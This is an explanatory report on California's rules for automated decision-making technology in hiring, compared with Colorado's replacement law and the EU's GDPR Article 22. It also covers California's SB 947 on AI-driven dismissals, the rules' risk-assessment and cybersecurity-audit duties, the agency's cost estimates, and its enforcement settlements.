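Suppose a woman in Fresno applies online for a job with a large retailer on February 1, 2027. The retailer's software scores each résumé and rejects everyone below a cutoff, and no recruiter looks at the results. Before she submits her résumé, the retailer must show her a notice explaining that software will score it, what information affects the score, and what happens to applicants with low scores.

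Her options depend on which exception, if any, the retailer relies on. If it relies on the hiring exception, the notice must name that exception, and she can neither opt out nor appeal. If it relies on the appeal exception, she cannot opt out, but she can ask a person to reconsider the result. If it relies on neither, she can opt out, and the retailer must use the alternative process it described in the notice. She would need to opt out promptly, because an opt-out after a rejection requires the retailer to stop processing her data with the software, but § 7221 does not require it to reopen the decision.

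The software rejects her on February 2. The retailer does not have to mention the software in its rejection email. If she asks for an explanation on February 3, the retailer must answer by March 20, or by May 4 if it gives a reason for the delay. An appeal filed the same day has the same deadlines. The ADMT rules do not require the retailer to hold the job open in the meantime.

If the explanation reveals that the software missed two years of her experience, she could use the CCPA's general right to correct inaccurate data. However, the ADMT rules do not mention correction, as *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes in comparing them with Colorado's law. The rules also do not require the retailer to score her again.

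If a retailer's recruiter properly reviews an applicant's score and résumé before rejecting her, the software that produced the score no longer counts as automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The retailer then doesn't owe her a pre-use notice, an opt-out, an appeal or an explanation of the score. She still has the ordinary CCPA rights, such as the right to obtain a copy of her data.

### The same rejection in Colorado

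Colorado passed a broad law on "high-risk" AI systems in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. President Trump's December 2025 executive order had singled out the law as excessive regulation. In April 2026 an AI developer challenged the law in federal court, and the Justice Department joined on the developer's side, according to Holland & Knight (2026). On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) identified the developer as xAI and warned that its lawsuit could delay the new law. In late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1, 2027 as the start date, the same day as California's.

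Colorado also uses the term ADMT, but with a much wider meaning. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies its main duties when a tool "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Ranking or scoring applicants can be enough. This is close to the "key factor" test that California abandoned, so having a recruiter review the score does not exempt the retailer. The law also has no minimum company size, and it covers insurance and essential government services.

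An applicant in Colorado would learn less before the decision than one in California, and more after it. Beforehand, the retailer only has to post a prominent public notice that it uses such a tool. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must describe the decision and the software's part in it, and tell her how to find out which product it used and where her data came from. She can correct factual errors, though not opinions or scores, and can ask for a human review. The reviewer must have training, consider the underlying evidence and "not default to the system output", a requirement aimed at automation bias. California's three-part test has no equivalent requirement. But Colorado requires a human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and it gives people no right to opt out. The retailer may withhold trade secrets, but it must tell her if it does.

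### The same rejection in the European Union

The EU prohibits some automated decisions by default. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. An employer can use such a system only if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorizes it or the applicant explicitly consents. If the employer relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can demand human intervention and contest the decision. California allows the same system by default if the employer gives notice and either lets applicants opt out or qualifies for an exception.

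The word "solely" seems to leave the same gap as California's definition, but the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in December 2023. A German woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the agency would not have to explain the score because it did not make the decision, and the lender could not explain it because it does not know how the score works. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells applicant scores to employers, even if a recruiter makes the final decision. But the ruling concerned credit, and courts would have to extend it to hiring.

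In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business, the court also held that a company cannot simply refuse an explanation by citing trade secrets. It must let a regulator or court weigh the secret against the person's rights. California's rules let the business make that judgment first. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would make the contract exception easier to use.

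| | California | Colorado | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects her alone | Allowed, with duties | Allowed, with duties | Prohibited unless an exception applies |
| A recruiter reviews the score and relies on it | No ADMT duties | Same duties if the score affected the outcome | Article 22 may still apply after SCHUFA |
| Automatic explanation after rejection | No | Yes, within 30 days | No, but she can request one |
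| Human review | Only if the employer offers appeals | On request, if commercially reasonable | On request under the contract and consent exceptions |

### Other California laws on automated decisions at work

The Fresno applicant may have a stronger claim under civil rights law. Regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 1, 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems. They cover software that makes an employment decision or "facilitates" a human one, a verb the privacy agency dropped from its own rules, so they still apply when a recruiter reviews the result. Employers with five or more employees are covered and must keep data from these systems for four years. The regulations do not give applicants a notice or an opt-out. Their main effect is on discrimination claims, where a court can consider whether the employer tested its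 software for bias. Discrimination also matters under the privacy agency's rules, because an employer whose screener unlawfully discriminates loses the hiring exception and owes applicants an opt-out or an appeal.

The Legislature tried to go further in 2025 with *CA SB7*, the first "No Robo Bosses Act". The bill would have added a new part on automated decision systems to the Labor Code and required employers to tell applicants when they used one in hiring. Newsom vetoed it that October. He objected that its notice requirements would cover even innocuous tools, and said the state should first see how well the privacy agency's new regulations worked.

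On September 30, 2026, three months before businesses had to comply with the ADMT rules, Newsom signed a successor, SB 947. The politics had changed. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reported that labor leaders had said his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support for any presidential campaign, and that he signed seven of them. The Senate had passed SB 947 by 28 votes to 10, according to the office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, and WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) quotes its complaint about "overly broad definitions or undefined standards".

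SB 947 covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system for either decision. No other state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). If an employer relies "primarily" on a system, a person must corroborate the result. That person could use evidence such as managers' evaluations, peer reviews and personnel files, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. The employer must then tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system, and describe the data behind the decision if the worker asks.

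SB 947 takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026). For the first half of that year, the ADMT rules will allow employers to let software fire people if they give notice and offer an opt-out or an appeal. From July, SB 947 will forbid employers to let software fire people. Once a person properly checks each dismissal, the software will usually fall outside the ADMT definition, and the worker will depend on SB 947 for notice. SB 947 requires notice after the decision, which the privacy agency chose not to require in its own rules.

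Newsom signed three other workplace bills the same day, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). SB 951 requires employers' advance notices of mass layoffs to disclose AI's role if AI wholly or largely caused the job losses. AB 1331 generally bans surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms. AB 1883 restricts AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems.

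## Risk assessments, cybersecurity audits, costs and enforcement

The 2025 regulations also require businesses to examine their own handling of personal information through risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. Businesses must do this whether or not anyone complains, whereas notices, opt-outs and explanations help only the people who use them. These duties apply to many companies that never use ADMT, and they account for most of the regulations' estimated cost.

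### Risk assessments

Under § 7150 of the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, a business must complete a risk assessment before it:

1. sells personal information or shares it for advertising;
2. processes sensitive personal information, such as precise location or medical details (payroll and some other routine personnel work is exempt);
3. uses ADMT for a significant decision;
4. uses software to infer such things as ability, health or reliability from systematic observation of job applicants, employees, contractors or students;
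5. uses software to infer such things from a person's presence in a sensitive location, such as a clinic or food pantry; or
6. uses personal information to train ADMT for significant decisions, or to train facial recognition, emotion recognition and similar technology.

The rule on observing workers applies to any automated processing, not only to ADMT. An employer that estimates productivity from keystroke logs must therefore assess the risks even if a manager makes every decision.

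The business must write a report that gives its specific purpose for processing personal information, the kinds of information involved and the minimum it needs. The report also covers how the business will collect and disclose the information, how long it will keep it and roughly how many consumers it concerns. For ADMT, the business must explain the system's logic, including any assumptions and limitations, and how it will use the output. It must list its safeguards and record whether it will go ahead with the processing. Someone with the authority to take part in that decision must approve the assessment.

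The business must also identify the benefits of the data use and the harm it could do to privacy, which can include discrimination or lower pay based on profiling. But it does not have to put either in the report, because § 7152 requires businesses to "identify and document in a risk assessment report" the purpose, the data and the safeguards, but only to "identify" the benefits and negative impacts. A business could therefore submit a complete report that leaves out the comparison of benefits and risks, which is the purpose of the assessment. The regulations repeat the statute's goal of restricting or prohibiting uses whose risks outweigh their benefits, but they do not expressly ban them.

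The duty to conduct risk assessments began on January 1, 2026 for new uses. For uses that started earlier and continue, the deadline is December 31, 2027. A business must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change.

By April 1, 2028, businesses must send the agency information about the assessments they carried out in 2026 and 2027, but not the reports themselves. They must provide the number of assessments for each of the six uses, the categories of personal information involved, and an executive's attestation under penalty of perjury. The agency or the Attorney General can demand the reports at any time, and the business then has 30 days to provide them. The November 2024 proposal would have required every business to submit abridged assessments, so there is some substance to the complaint by EPIC's John Davisson that the agency had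 hollowed out these rules. An agency with about 60 positions could not have read most of the abridged assessments, but it could have searched them for suspicious cases.

### Cybersecurity audits

A business must have a yearly cybersecurity audit if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. It must also have one if its revenue exceeds the CCPA's threshold and, in the previous year, it processed the personal information of at least 250,000 consumers or households, or the sensitive information of at least 50,000 consumers.

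The auditor may be an employee or an outsider, but must be qualified and independent. Auditors may not assess security procedures they helped write, and the head of an in-house audit team must report to an executive who does not run cybersecurity. The regulations list 18 components for auditors to examine where they apply, from encryption to disaster recovery. Auditors cannot rely mainly on management's word. Their report must describe the weaknesses that put personal information at risk and the company's timetable for fixing them. A company can reuse an audit it commissioned for another purpose if that audit meets the same requirements.

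The agency does not automatically receive the audit report either. The executive responsible for the audit certifies, under penalty of perjury, that the business completed it and did not try to influence the auditor. A company with serious weaknesses can truthfully sign this. The first certification is due on a date that depends on revenue:

| Annual revenue | First audit covers | Certification due |
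|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million | 2027 | April 1, 2028 |
| $50 million to $100 million | 2028 | April 1, 2029 |
| Under $50 million | 2029 | April 1, 2030 |

The same package added an article on how the CCPA applies to insurance companies and updated older rules, including those on opt-out links and requests to correct data.

### What the agency expects the rules to cost

Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, modeled the economic effects of the original proposal for the agency. They estimated that 52,326 businesses would together pay $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of about $1 billion a year over ten years. After the board narrowed the rules in May 2025, the agency cut its estimate of the ten-year direct cost from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*:

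| Part of the package | Ten-year cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $3,438 million | 71% |
| Risk assessments | $621 million | 13% |
| ADMT | $448 million | 9% |
| Updates to older rules | $328 million | 7% |

The agency expects 5,233 firms, or 10% of the original total, to fall under the ADMT rules. The average cost per firm would be about $86,000 over ten years. The agency based the 10% on its "knowledge and expertise" about how businesses use the technology, so the true number could be quite different.

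Only part of the $4.9 billion difference is a saving for businesses. The agency estimated that simpler requirements would save them money by cutting the hours needed for an audit by 25%. It also corrected its baseline, which had included a 30% reduction in hours only for companies already using a recognized security framework. Because existing law already requires reasonable security, the agency decided that it should have applied this reduction to every company. The correction lowers the estimate but does not reduce what businesses will pay, and the agency did not separate the two effects in its statement.

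The estimated ten-year benefits rose from $186 billion to $282 billion, although the final rules are less demanding. The whole estimate consists of cybercrime losses that businesses would avoid because of the audits and risk assessments. The agency assigned no dollar value to the benefits of the ADMT rules, and said that gains such as transparency and control over personal information could not yet be quantified. The $282 billion therefore does not support the ADMT rules, whose supporters have to argue that notices, opt-outs and explanations are worth $448 million.

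### The dispute over the estimates

The benefit figure deserves little confidence in any case. Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, a memo for the California Chamber of Commerce, found an averaging error in the first model, which projected cybercrime losses from their growth since 2016. The model divided the total percentage increase by the number of years to get a yearly rate, then compounded that rate.

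For example, if losses quadruple in two years by doubling each year, their annual growth rate is 100%. Dividing the total increase of 300% by two gives 150% instead, and compounding that rate would make losses grow more than sixfold in two years. Using the correct method, Genest and Williams estimate the losses of California businesses in 2036 at $9.2 billion, not $105.2 billion.

They are right about the arithmetic, but two other assumptions matter. The model multiplied the projected losses by five, on the assumption that only 20% of losses are reported, and then counted 12.6% of the total as losses the regulations would prevent. Genest and Williams objected that the 20% came from an FBI finding about how many ransomware crimes victims report, not how much money they lose. The 12.6% came from an IBM study of factors such as shortages of security staff, which have no clear connection to the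 audits. If both assumptions are kept and only the growth rate is corrected, the benefit in 2036 falls from about $66 billion to about $6 billion. This is still more than the yearly cost, but it depends on the two doubtful percentages.

Genest and Williams also thought the cost estimates were too low. The model included wages but not benefits such as health insurance, and it left out the ongoing cost of a manual process for people who opt out of ADMT. It also excluded tens of thousands of out-of-state companies that sell to Californians, on the ground that they are not California businesses. CalChamber (2025) repeated the criticism during the formal comment period.

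The California Department of Finance (2024), which reviews such estimates, had generally agreed with the method but asked the agency to justify some results, including a projected rise of nearly 36% in investment across the state.

The agency's later cuts addressed part of the cost complaint by removing the opt-out from behavioral advertising and many of the ADMT uses that would have needed a manual alternative. The final count of affected firms starts from the same 52,326 businesses, so it still omits out-of-state companies. The agency defended its benefit estimates, maintaining that the reduction in cybercrime would keep growing once all the audits were in place and that its figures left out many benefits it could not measure. Its new estimate for the tenth year, $111 billion, is 67% above the old one. The first model assumed that losses from corporate data breaches would grow by 66% a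 year, so much of the increase may come simply from ending the ten-year period a year later.

### How the agency enforces the law

Anyone can file a sworn complaint, and the agency must tell the complainant what it did in response and why. It can also investigate on its own initiative or after an anonymous tip. Before a case goes to an administrative hearing, the agency holds an informal and usually private proceeding to decide whether there is probable cause, meaning evidence that supports a reasonable belief that the business violated the CCPA. The business cannot appeal that finding. It can settle at any point before or during the hearing. The board must approve the settlement, which then becomes public and has the force of a board order.

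The CCPA allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation is intentional or involves a child under 16. The state adjusts these amounts for inflation. One faulty web form can affect thousands of people, so total fines can reach millions of dollars.

The agency published two enforcement advisories before its first large CCPA settlement. In April 2024 it warned businesses not to demand excessive personal information from people making privacy requests. The warning applied data minimization, the principle that a company should collect no more data than it needs. In September 2024 the agency addressed dark patterns, interfaces that steer people away from a choice, and called for plain language and equally easy options. The 2025 settlements with Honda and the clothing retailer Todd Snyder involved similar problems, according to the timeline in Anderson and McCulloh's staff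 presentation to the board, *Reducing Friction in the Exercise of Privacy Rights*.

| Company | Decision | Main violations alleged | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | March 2025 | Demanded unnecessary information; made opting out harder than opting in | $632,500 |
| Todd Snyder | May 2025 | Demanded unnecessary information; failed to process opt-outs | $345,178 |
| Tractor Supply | September 2025 | Ignored opt-out signals; failed to tell job applicants their rights | $1.35 million |
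| Ford | February 2026 | Made people verify themselves before opting out | About $375,000 |
| PlayOn Sports | February 2026 | Offered no adequate opt-out; ignored opt-out signals | $1.1 million |
| FedEx | November 2026 | Falsely denied selling or sharing data; ignored opt-out signals | $2.975 million |
| Hertz | November 2026 | Ignored opt-out signals; made opting out harder than necessary | $1.55 million |
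| Data brokers (17 actions) | Various | Mostly failure to register | $45,000 for Datamasters; $36,400 for SalesIntel |

The FedEx fine is the largest the agency has imposed on its own. The order also requires the company to list its online trackers and test its opt-outs every quarter, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026). A week later, the agency imposed a stricter order on the clothing company Filson, requiring it to stop selling and sharing data from Californians' devices until it could certify compliance. The agency accepted a fine of $217,987 because Filson could not pay a multimillion-dollar fine. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) announced both the Filson order and the Hertz settlement.

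Small violations can also lead to large fines. White & Case noted that PlayOn, which sells tickets to high school sports events, ran only one targeted advertising campaign on its ticketing platform during the period in question. PlayOn had sent people to outside advertising networks to opt out, which the agency did not accept as a substitute for the company's own opt-out. The data brokers' fines are much lower. Inside Privacy reported the fine against Datamasters, and Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reported the fine against SalesIntel, which had registered late. The agency's August 2026 case against LocateSmarter was its first against a data broker under both the Delete Act and the CCPA.

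### Work with other regulators

In May 2026 the agency, the Attorney General and several district attorneys secured the largest CCPA penalty so far, $12.75 million from General Motors over its use of data from connected cars. The law firm Pillsbury described it as the first data minimization case under the CCPA. The Attorney General also brings cases alone, and has settled with Disney for $2.75 million (Duball, *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date*) and with Lyft for $1.8 million (California Attorney General, *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview*, 2026).

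In April 2025 the agency and regulators from other states formed the bipartisan Consortium of Privacy Regulators to coordinate their work. The agency has also signed cooperation agreements with the data protection authorities of France, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

### The audit of gig platforms

The agency can audit a company without suspecting a violation, for example if the company's data use poses a significant risk to privacy. It set up an Audits Division in February 2026. On July 21 the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) announced the division's first audit of a whole sector, covering app-based transportation, delivery and task services. Skadden's *CalPrivacy's New Audits Division Launches Its First Sectoral Audit* (2026) compared the audit to the Federal Trade Commission's market studies.

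The auditors are checking whether the platforms answer workers' and customers' requests for their data fully and within the 45-day limit. The CCPA right to this data predates the ADMT rules, and the audit does not test compliance with those rules. But the platforms use software to set drivers' earnings and suspend their accounts, and from January such decisions will probably count as significant if no human properly reviews them. Sabrina Ross, the agency's chief privacy auditor, linked the audit to automated decisions: "You cannot contest a decision made by an algorithm without the underlying data."

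### Enforcing the ADMT rules

The agency has not begun enforcing the ADMT rules, but its existing cases show that it follows up on its warnings, will fine large companies and takes job applicants' rights seriously. The Tractor Supply decision was the first to address privacy notices for applicants, according to Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency issues record $1.35M fine to retailer* (2025), and the investigation began with a consumer complaint.

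The cases provide much less evidence about whether the agency can prove an ADMT violation. Investigators can find a broken opt-out by visiting a website, but they would probably need internal records or testimony to show that a retailer's recruiters approve scores without analyzing them. Applicants who never received a notice are also unlikely to complain. The CCPA cases in the table all settled, so none tested the agency's reading of the law at a contested hearing.

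The fines are high enough to deter a company that expects to be caught. Even Filson's reduced fine was more than twice the estimated average cost of complying with the ADMT rules for ten years. However, the agency has reached only about nine CCPA settlements since March 2025, and it expects the ADMT rules to cover more than 5,000 firms. Its enforcement staff will also start the year under an acting head, Lara Kehoe Hoffman, unless the agency fills the post before then. Kemp is leaving at the same time.

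The agency could be lenient about early mistakes, since it may consider a company's good-faith efforts to comply and how new a requirement is. It will get its first count of ADMT use from the risk assessment submissions due in April 2028. A large employer that reports no assessments for ADMT may have people review every decision, but the agency could ask it to prove that.
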